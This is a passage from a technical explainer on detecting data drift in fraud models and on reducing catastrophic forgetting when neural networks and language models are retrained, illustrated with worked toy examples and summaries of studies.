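Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can handle many features at once. The user chooses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

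Suppose the kernel is 1 if two purchases are both at home or both abroad, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the share of purchases abroad rose from 20 to 60 per cent. The kernel then averages 0.68 over pairs of old purchases, 0.52 over pairs of new ones, and 0.44 over pairs with one of each, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. A permutation test shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If few of the shuffles give a value as large as 0.32, chance is an unlikely explanation.

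The next table applies this kernel to all the earlier examples. It also gives the error rate of the fraud model, which blocks every purchase abroad. An error is either an honest purchase blocked or a fraud missed.

| Situation | MMD² | Error rate | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0 | 18.8% | 8 |
| Covariate shift | 0.32 | 54.4% | 4 |
| Label shift | 0.0006 | 19.1% | 18 |
| Concept drift | 0 | 22.0% | 24 |

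The concept drift in that example left P(X) unchanged, so no test on inputs alone can detect it, however large the sample. Covariate shift left the model's probabilities correct but had the largest effect on both MMD² and the error rate. The number of missed frauds is a better guide here than either measure, so a bank should probably track different kinds of error separately.

*What Changed* (2026) reports similar results from experiments with artificial streams. D3, a drift detector that uses only inputs, missed every case of concept drift. The detectors that use errors raised alarms on pure covariate shift, even after they were tuned to avoid false alarms on unchanging data.

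A shift in the data can be large and real without harming a model. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on a dataset of 590,000 card transactions. Of its 428 features, 190 had shifted at a significance level of 0.001, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one. Yet models trained on the earlier data didn't consistently get worse.

### Late labels and repeated tests

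A bank that handles thousands of purchases a day processes DDM's 239 cases in a few hours. But if customers take six weeks to report fraud, the alarm comes six weeks late.

Early labels can also be systematically wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of purchases are fraudulent, but customers report only half of the frauds within two weeks. A bank that counts every unreported purchase as legitimate will put the latest fraud rate at 0.5 per cent and may think fraud has halved. To avoid this error, it has to wait for the remaining reports or correct for the usual delay. Some labels never arrive, because a bank that blocks a purchase may not find out whether it was legitimate.

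Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A daily test at the 5 per cent level has a 51 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in two weeks, if the days are independent. Even at the 1 per cent level, the chance over a year is 97 per cent. Dividing the level by the number of tests keeps the overall risk down, but each test then needs a larger shift to raise an alarm.

That correction doesn't deal with dependence between cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports tests whose thresholds were set on shuffled data. On two real streams in their original order, the false-alarm rates were between 0.68 and 0.99. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the tests with almost no power to detect the target corruption. A bank that calibrates its alarm on shuffled purchases could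 easily have the same problem.

### Allowing for expected changes of context

Drift detectors can raise alarms about expected changes. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) imagine a model that classifies photographs of animals. Its training set covers day and night, so a batch from one night, with only wolves and owls in it, looks very different from the whole set. An ordinary drift test would raise an alarm every night, but an owl in a daytime batch might be worth an alarm.

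Making the test less sensitive would reduce the nightly alarms, but it would also hide changes that matter. Cobb and Van Looveren compare cases from similar contexts instead:

1. The user chooses what to monitor and which context may vary, such as the time of day.
2. The method sets aside some of the recent contexts, for example a quarter of them. For each one, it computes a weighted MMD in which only old and recent cases from similar contexts count for much.
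3. It averages these values. Contexts that don't occur in the recent data have little effect.
4. It estimates the probability that a case from each context is recent, and uses those probabilities to reassign the labels "old" and "recent" at random many times. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a larger average than the real one.

The last step replaces ordinary shuffling, which would spread the night photographs evenly between the two batches and so remove the difference in context that the test should allow for.

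In a simulation, even a slight narrowing of the recent contexts made the false-alarm rates of ordinary tests badly wrong, while the context-aware test stayed accurate. A simpler method, which picks old cases with matching contexts and runs an ordinary test on them, also did well in the simulation but failed on a harder problem. That problem used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the context was the model's own predictions across six groups of objects. The context-aware test detected the change better than ordinary MMD when only one or two groups had changed, but there was little difference with three or more.

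The method needs old data from every context in which it is used, so it can't check for drift on the first night if all the training photographs were taken in daytime. It also depends on the user's choice of context. If a bank lets the mix of countries vary, for instance, it will get no alarm when a gang makes a large number of purchases from one country, provided those purchases look like earlier ones from there. And without labels, the method still can't detect a change in P(Y|X) that doesn't change the distribution of the inputs.

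Staff can't always tell from statistics alone how to respond to an alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Its engineers see a sudden drop in logged visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineers should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed what younger users do, they should retrain the model. If someone has changed the format of the data, they should repair it. The drop could look the same in all three cases, so the engineers have to check the marketing calendar, news of competitors and the error logs.

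Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies that use such information to monitor models. They classify it by whether it concerns the outside world or the technical infrastructure, whether it describes a current state, a structure or a requirement, and how formally people record it. They report that much of it is kept in chat messages and private notes, and that engineers invent rules such as raising an alarm when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10 per cent. The review doesn't measure how many false alarms better records would prevent.

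### How the drift detectors compare

The ranking of drift detectors depends heavily on the model whose errors they monitor. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compares several detectors on the same artificial stream with gradual drift, using three models: naive Bayes, a simple statistical model; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces outdated branches.

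| Model | Drift detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay (cases) | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

DDM raised far fewer false alarms than ADWIN with naive Bayes, but nearly five times as many with the Hoeffding tree. The short delay of 358 cases in the last row is misleading because DDM missed four-fifths of the drifts there.

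For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues ran ten drift detectors on 16 datasets with nine settings of a single simple model. They combined the results into one score:

score = share of drifts detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − delay as a share of the maximum allowed)

A drift detector that finds 8 of 10 drifts, raises 2 false alarms and takes half the allowed time scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. Repeated alarms about the same drift don't lower the score.

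ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was more prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley, an older test for a lasting change in an average, raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift, and no detector was best on every measure. All ten detectors ran with their default settings, so some might do better after tuning.

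*What Changed* reports much worse results for DDM, which raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting the researchers tried. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift in SEA, a standard artificial stream, and ADWIN missed 60 per cent of those drifts. That experiment used an online logistic model, which may explain some of the disagreement.

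Even the definition of "false alarm rate" varies. Iovine and colleagues define it as the share of alarms that are false, excluding repeats, whereas *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it as the number of false alarms per unit of time. Under the second definition, two false alarms in a week give a much higher rate than two in a year, even if the share of alarms that are false is the same.

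### Windows, weights and ensembles

A bank can also adapt without detecting drift, by training only on a sliding window of the most recent cases. Suppose it is estimating a fraud rate that jumps from 10 to 20 per cent. After 100 more cases, a window of 100 cases contains only new data, while a window of 10,000 still gives an estimate of about 10.1 per cent. But when the rate is stable at 10 per cent, the short window's estimate typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, compared with 0.3 for the long window.

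Weighting recent cases more heavily avoids a sharp cut-off. A common rule is

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × latest result

With λ = 0.01, a case loses half its weight after 69 further cases. In the same example, the estimate 69 cases after the jump would therefore be about 15 per cent. A larger λ makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier.

Windows and weights discard data by age, so neither keeps a rule that will be useful again in December. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so it can update some of them and leave the rest unchanged. The adaptive random forest, by Gomes and colleagues, is an ensemble of decision trees. AlQabbany and Azmi (2021) describe how it works in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Adaptive Random Forest for Handling Concept Drift*.

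In the basic scheme, each tree trains on each new case a random number of times, so the trees learn from different samples. The probability is 37 per cent for zero times, 37 per cent for once, 18 per cent for twice and 8 per cent for more. The algorithm also monitors each tree separately for drift. It starts training a replacement in the background after a warning, and swaps it in after a drift signal.

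Unlike the single model under DDM, a forest can therefore adapt without restarting from 130 cases. But if every tree gets worse at once, the algorithm may replace them all, losing the old rule.

In *How do I update my model*, Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2022) used another kind of updatable forest, which adds new trees as data arrive. They predicted the outcomes of business processes, such as a patient's treatment, on real and artificial records. Leaving the model unchanged wasn't good enough. The best predictions came from adding trees and from full retraining on old and new data, with a new search for good settings. Full retraining could take hours or days, while adding trees was almost immediate.

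### When to retrain

A bank can retrain its model on a schedule or wait for a trigger. Dasari compared the two policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The main data stream had 10,000 cases, and the rule changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect only after a delay. The table shows accuracy after the change for a linear model that stayed unchanged between retrainings.

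| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule was clearly better for sudden and gradual drift, and its disadvantage for recurring drift could have been due to chance. It also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets with artificial drift added. On LUFlow network-intrusion records, it reached 84.4 per cent, compared with 75.8 for the threshold and 71.2 for ADWIN. On LendingClub loans, the figures were 70.4, 66.7 and 69.2 per cent, respectively.

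The limit on retraining explains much of this result. With short delays, the threshold policy retrained 11.7 times on average before the sudden drift, in response to random variation, and never afterwards. Longer delays raised its accuracy from 49.3 to 71.7 per cent because it couldn't start another retraining while one was under way, so it still had some left when the rule changed. The fixed schedule always kept about half its retrainings for the second half of the stream. A trigger with a minimum gap between retrainings might therefore do about as well as the schedule.

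When the model also took a small training step after every case, its accuracy on the artificial stream was between 77.1 and 77.4 per cent whichever policy was used, even without any full retraining. This favours continual updates for a linear model whose labels arrive immediately, but a bank has to wait for its labels. Dasari measured accuracy only on the current data, so the result would not show whether the model had forgotten the old rule.

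A drop in accuracy alone doesn't justify retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes, and this trade-off depends on how well the model will perform in future. Suppose a new model would prevent 200 mistakes a week, each costing €5, and retraining costs €3,000. Retraining pays for itself only if the improvement lasts more than three weeks.

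### Retraining on a temporary disruption

If conditions return to normal quickly, retraining can do harm even when it costs nothing. Suppose a bank blocks purchases with an estimated fraud probability above 5 per cent. In a normal week, it handles 1,000 purchases that repeat an earlier one within a minute, and 200 of them are fraudulent. The model estimates their fraud probability at 20 per cent, so the bank blocks them all.

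Then a payment company has technical trouble for two weeks. Honest customers press "pay" again, and the number of repeats rises to 10,000 a week. Only 200 of these, or 2 per cent, are fraudulent. The old model now blocks 9,800 honest purchases a week. But the labels take two weeks to arrive, so by the time the bank can retrain on the whole disruption, the payment company has fixed the fault.

If the bank retrains on its latest four weeks of labelled data, half of them from the disruption, the data will contain 800 frauds among 22,000 repeats, a rate of 3.6 per cent. The retrained model will let repeats through, and the bank will miss 200 frauds a week until the next retraining. With ten weeks of data, eight of them normal, the estimate would be 7.1 per cent and the model would keep blocking repeats. The old model, which estimated 20 per cent, would have been right again without retraining.

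Direct evidence of this kind of harm from real deployments is hard to find. The nearest results are Dasari's, on LendingClub loans. When the model already updated after every case, accuracy was slightly lower with scheduled retraining (70.2 per cent) than without it (71.5 per cent). Dasari attributes the difference to each full retraining using a small batch of recent data, which briefly discarded what the model had learned before.

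In the recurring streams, where the rule switched every 1,000 cases, even retraining on a fixed schedule did better on average than never retraining. But when the wait for a new model rose from 11 to 520 cases, about half the time each rule lasted, the fixed schedule's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points, compared with less than one point under sudden or gradual drift.

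## Updating a neural network without losing earlier abilities

Retraining keeps a model current but can cause interference, which the new data alone can't prevent. In the two-weight example, training on task B moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), although (0, 1) would have solved both tasks. Any remedy has to add information about task A, and the remedies differ mainly in what they keep to provide it.

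### Replay

Replay keeps examples. The engineer mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into the new training data and minimises a combined loss:

total loss = loss on new examples + r × loss on replayed examples

In the two-weight example, replaying A's single example while training on B leads to the weights (0, 1) for any positive r, because no other weights give zero loss on both tasks. A smaller r only slows training. With r = 0.1, the slowest part of the error shrinks about four times more slowly than with r = 1.

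*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* observes that a fairly small amount of replay can be enough, because learning something usually takes more training than retaining it. The most useful old examples to replay may be those that resemble the new data, since the new data should interfere little with unrelated ones. A bank training a model on gift-card fraud might therefore replay other online purchases before petrol station purchases.

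Replay also works on language models. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on TRACE, a sequence of language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had the worst backward transfer without protection, at −13.93 points. The paper's method, which replays answers the model itself generated, raised this to −2.29 with a 1 per cent replay budget and −0.65 with 10 per cent.

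The paper reports that the first of those results represents 46 per cent less forgetting than tuned ordinary replay. That implies about −4.2 points for ordinary replay, presumably with the same budget, so the simplest method removed about 70 per cent of the forgetting. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the answers evidently matters as well as their source.

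Storing old examples and training on them again takes storage and computing time, and both grow with the number of tasks if each needs its own share of examples. If the bank had to delete its old data, it can train a second model to generate substitutes. But good generative models are hard to train on complex data, especially when they too have to learn from a changing stream.

Replay also preserves labels that have gone out of date, which pull the model back towards the old rule.

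### Weight penalties

A second approach keeps no examples, only a record of the old weights and how much each one mattered. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It trains on task B with this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ is the list of weights, L_B is the loss on task B, and θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after training on A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with F_i as the spring's stiffness.

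F_i comes from the diagonal of a table called the Fisher information matrix. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition, which amounts to

F_i = average of [∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i]², evaluated at θ = θ*_A

The bracket contains the slope of the log-probability of output y as weight i changes. The average is taken over the old inputs x and, for each input, over outputs y sampled from the trained model's probabilities rather than taken from the true labels. If changing a weight has no effect on any of these probabilities, F_i is zero and the weight can change freely.

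For the two-weight model, we can treat the output f as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, so that log p = −½(y − f)² plus a constant. The slope for weight i is then (y − f) × x_i. The average of (y − f)² is 1, so F_i is simply x_i². Task A's input is (1, 1), which makes both stiffnesses 1. With λ = 1, the loss to minimise is

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5), where the output is 0.75 on A (target 1) and 0.25 on B (target 0). Unprotected training gave 0.5 and 0, so the penalty halves the error on A but raises the error on B by the same amount. Changing λ doesn't reduce the sum of the two errors, which is always 0.5. With λ = 9, for example, the outputs are 0.95 on A and 0.45 on B.

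The full Fisher matrix also has entries off the diagonal, one for each pair of weights. In this example they are x_i × x_j, which is again 1, and the penalty becomes

½[(w₁ − 0.5) + (w₂ − 0.5)]² = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

That is exactly the loss on A, so the minimum is at (0, 1) and both tasks are solved. The diagonal version fails because it charges for each weight's movement separately. It penalises a rise in the second weight even when the rise would cancel out a fall in the first. (The full matrix is perfect here only because the loss on A is itself quadratic. In a deep network, it approximates the old loss near the old weights and can be badly wrong further away.)

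Engineers use the diagonal because the full matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a compromise for diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. It approximates the matrix with a single list of numbers v, so that the entry for weights i and j is v_i × v_j. The two-weight example has this form, with v = (1, 1), so storing two numbers would be enough to recover (0, 1). Tasks with many different examples will usually need more than one such list for an exact answer.

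Even the diagonal version can work well, because a large network often has many sets of weights that solve the new task, and some may be close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty equally strong for every weight preserved the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC allowed it to learn both.

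"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" reports an experiment in which agents were trained on ten Atari games, with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that limits changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks. Agents could score up to 1 point per game, with 1 meaning human-level play or better. With ordinary training, the total score never rose above 1, while agents with EWC learned several games. Those agents also had some weights reserved for each game and a separate short-term store of examples for each, so the improvement can't be credited to EWC alone.

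Later results depend a good deal on how the programmer computes F_i. Van de Ven compared several ways of computing it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, split into five tasks of two classes each. The task's identity was always available to the network.

| How the programmer computed F_i | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.53% | 627 seconds |
| Exactly, on all old examples | 84.91% | 972 seconds |
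| Exactly, on 500 old examples | 84.57% | 668 seconds |
| From batches of 128 examples | 83.38% | 667 seconds |

The batch method is probably the most common, because popular code libraries use it. It adds up the slopes in a batch before squaring them, so slopes of +1 and −1 from two examples cancel to zero, even though the weight matters to both. On an easier set of tasks, the batch method matched the exact one but needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. A researcher who copies λ from another paper could therefore get poor results and wrongly blame EWC.

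Weight penalties have a more basic problem in class-incremental learning. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, claims to prove that they give a network no criterion for distinguishing classes learned at different stages of training. If a network learned to recognize cats first, replaying cat pictures while it learns dogs does provide that criterion.

### Distillation from the old model

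A network's weights matter only for the behaviour they produce, and in a deep network it is hard to predict how changing one weight will affect that behaviour. Distillation protects the behaviour directly. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the old model, runs it on a chosen set of inputs called anchor points, and penalises the new model for giving different answers on those inputs.

The result depends on the choice of anchor points. Suppose the two-weight model trains on B with one anchor point and equal weight on the two losses. If the anchor is A's input, the frozen copy outputs 1, which is the correct target, and training ends at (0, 1), just as with replay. If the anchor is B's input, the copy outputs 0.5 but B's label is 0, and training ends at a compromise of (0.25, 0.5), the same as with diagonal EWC. If the anchor is (0, 1), the model can match the copy there without changing the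 second weight, so training ends at (0, 0.5), the same as with no protection.

Li and Hoiem's "learning without forgetting" uses the new task's inputs as anchor points, so it needs no old data. It gives the old and new tasks separate outputs, which avoids the direct conflict in the toy example. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, using new inputs as anchor points tends to work well when the tasks' inputs have a similar structure, such as all being natural photographs, but nothing guarantees that new inputs will suit old tasks. Random patterns can be adequate anchor points for simple problems.

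Distillation requires storing a second model and running it on every anchor point. It also passes on the old model's mistakes. If the bank distils from a detector that gives gift-card purchases a 1 per cent chance of fraud, training penalises the new detector for moving towards 20 per cent. Replaying examples from before the change has the same fault, but the bank can remove or relabel individual examples.

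### Gradient projection

All of these methods change the loss. Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and changes the step. After training on A, the engineer stores the directions in which moving the weights would alter A's outputs. During training on B, the computer removes the part of each gradient g that lies along them. For one stored direction v, the rule is

projected gradient = g − [(g·v) / (v·v)] × v

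The two-weight model's output for A is w₁ + w₂, so v is (1, 1). The gradient for B is (w₁, 0), and its projection is (w₁/2, −w₁/2). Every step therefore lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. The weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), and the output for A stays at 1.

This is the best result of any method so far, but training on a third task could not change either weight. The stored directions for A and B are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and any change to the two weights is a combination of these. Large networks have far more directions available, but storing each one takes one number per weight, or 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per number. The directions also change as the weights of a deep network change, so the protection is only approximate.

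Gradient episodic memory, a less strict method, stores old examples and is designed to block only steps that would raise the loss on them. In practice, it intervenes when the gradients for the old and new tasks have a negative dot product. It allows steps that also help the old task, so positive backward transfer is possible. The method requires calculating gradients for both old and new tasks throughout training. The check can also miss the first harmful step if the model has learned the old task perfectly, because the gradient on that task is then zero.

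### Separate and added weights

The surest way to protect earlier abilities is to freeze the old weights and store new learning in separate ones. For language models, a common method is the low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model, which avoids the need for a separate network for every task.

Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights. Let W be such a table, with d rows and k columns. The adapter adds the product of two much thinner tables:

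W′ = W + UV

U has d rows and r columns, and V has r rows and k columns. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, U and V together contain 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. The engineer trains only U and V, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

But the guarantee applies only while the adapter is off. Suppose the two-weight model stays frozen at (0.5, 0.5), and an adapter for B adds (−0.5, 0). With the adapter on, B's output is correct, but A's output is 0.5, as bad as after ordinary training. The system therefore has to be told which task it is facing or learn to tell the tasks apart, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* points out is itself a class-incremental problem.

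Sharing one adapter across all tasks removes the need to choose between adapters, but interference returns because later tasks overwrite the adapter's weights. Adding a new adapter for each task increases the size of the tables in this example by about 40 per cent after 100 tasks. That growth may be worthwhile for a bank with a few known product lines, but it is less so when new kinds of fraud keep appearing without labels.

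### Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Much of the recent research on language models concerns the training procedure. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training data is "on-policy" when the current version of the model generated it.

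Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two procedures on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one new task and then tested it on several others, including mathematics and safety. For fine-tuning, they used only correct answers from a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which generates several answers to each question and favours those that score better than the rest of the group. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, and a negative loss means that accuracy improved.

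| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
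| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The difference is large, but the gains aren't equal, and we might expect a model that learns more of a new task to forget more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) controlled for this by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each procedure reached. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning kept much more of the old ability. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

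Some of the loss in these experiments may be spurious forgetting. After fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, Chen and colleagues' Llama model won none of its comparisons with GPT-4 on a conversation test, down from 41.6 per cent. The model seems more likely to have started answering everything like a puzzle than to have lost all its ability to converse. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a better prompt revived lost behaviour, but they don't report trying either on their own models. The drop still matters to users, because they see only the model's behaviour.

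### Why on-policy data might help

Both groups tried to find out which feature of reinforcement learning helps preserve earlier abilities. One candidate was the penalty many versions apply for moving away from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use this penalty, and when Chen and colleagues removed it, their results hardly changed except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

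GRPO might also forget less because it learns from wrong answers, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with two further procedures. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and the model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. The other used both correct and incorrect answers from outside the model, and the results resembled those of fine-tuning. This suggests that forgetting is reduced by training on the model's own answers, known as on-policy data.

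The training data also have to be updated as the model changes. Chen and colleagues found that models still forgot a great deal when fine-tuned on correct answers they had generated before training began. Models that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing. This is useful in practice because generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step.

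Shenfeld and colleagues explain the effect by how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) × ln[p(y)/q(y)]

Suppose a model asked for 2 + 2 answers "4" 50 per cent of the time, "four" 30 per cent and "5" 20 per cent. It could be updated in many ways to always answer correctly. The correct model closest to the original keeps "4" and "four" in the same ratio, at 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, and its divergence from the original is 0.22. A model that always answers "four" is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.20. Reinforcement learning rewards both wordings equally, so it tends towards the closest model, while fine-tuning on a teacher who always writes "four" leads to the model that only answers "four".

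Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct solution. To test whether the divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to classify digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it further to label digits as odd or even, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the divergence explained 71 per cent.

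In the most persuasive test, the small network was fine-tuned on the correct labels closest to its original answers, which could be calculated for this network. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning has no special power to prevent forgetting, at least in this network, and fine-tuning on well-chosen answers can do better.

### Evidence against the KL explanation

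In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but between the two kinds of fine-tuning, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. For example, when a small Llama model was trained on general knowledge using its own original answers, the divergence was 39.3 and the model lost 34.6 points. With the larger model's answers, the divergence was higher, at 48.4, but the loss was smaller, at 28.9 points.

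In that example, fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers, in their original proportions, should have caused very little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves prove that this is the correct solution closest to the original model. The model probably forgot more because it trained repeatedly on at most five answers per question and overshot that solution, as its large final divergence from the original model suggests. Choosing the right target therefore doesn't prevent forgetting if training goes past it.

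*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) conflicts more directly with the expectation that larger divergence brings more forgetting. Its model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the fine-tuned one, despite a larger divergence. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning reorganising the internal parts of the network that did the old task, while reinforcement learning mostly reused them. By contrast, *GFT* (2026) found the expected pattern in a small Qwen mathematics model, with fine-tuning producing both the largest divergence and the most forgetting.

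Forgetting may instead depend on the size of the weight changes. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did in every layer, and suggests that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. The small network's results count against this as a general rule, but they don't rule it out for language models. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more training.

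*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how fine-tuning on correct answers can make a network give wrong ones. Each possible answer's score is the sum of one part for its meaning and one for its wording, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that, for one question, every wording of the right answer scores 2 and every wording of the wrong answer scores 1.5. If fine-tuning on a teacher's style adds 1 to one wording of the wrong answer, that wording scores 2.5 and the network gives it. The teacher's own answers were all correct, but fine-tuning also raised the score of its preferred wording on questions where that wording gives a wrong answer.

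Liang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning causes some forgetting in this way for at least a limited period of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model starts with a perfect score on the old task and no preference between wordings. Real language models start with strong preferences, so reinforcement learning may still cause some forgetting in practice.

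The theoretical analysis in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also favours reinforcement learning, but its target explicitly includes the old behaviour, which makes retention less surprising. For fine-tuning, the paper finds that if a share λ of the data comes from replay, the ideal fitted model gives the old behaviour probability λ. Replay at 10 per cent would then preserve only 10 per cent of the old behaviour, far less than Qwen retained on TRACE. This is probably because real prompts usually show which task the model is facing, so it doesn't have to split its probability between the old and new answers.

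Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated a model's answers as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve to its target and left the old-knowledge curve almost intact, but began to damage it as the target moved further away. When they used only one curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning did.

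A more practical limit is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, which makes it hard to teach facts that have changed. Suppose a model trained before 2020 is asked how many countries are in the European Union, and it answers 27, the current number, once in every 1,000 attempts and 28 the rest of the time. A group of five attempts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing the right answer, so nearly every group gives the model nothing to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning can supply "27" directly. The models in these experiments could already do the tasks in part, so the results are better evidence about improving a skill than about correcting an outdated answer.

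### Whether interference is unavoidable

*Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025) claims to prove formally that any method that learns by adjusting weights to minimise a loss will suffer catastrophic forgetting when it trains on a different task. If that were right, the methods above could reduce forgetting but never eliminate it.

Ibias defines catastrophic forgetting as any change, however small, in the outputs for old training inputs. This is much stricter than the usual definition. If new data correctly raised a bank model's estimates for old gift-card purchases, the change would count as catastrophic forgetting.

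The proof also contains a mistake. It relies on an earlier theorem that two sets of weights can give the same outputs on *both* the old and the new training inputs only if the weights are identical. Ibias applies this theorem to a model whose outputs have changed on the new inputs but not on the old ones, and concludes that its weights can't have changed. But the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the outputs to match on the new inputs too.

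A small change to the two-weight example gives a counterexample. If the new task has input (1, −1) and target 1, ordinary gradient descent on that task alone moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). The output for the new input rises from 0 to 1, while the output for A stays at 1. The model therefore learns the new task by minimising a loss without forgetting anything, even by the strict definition.

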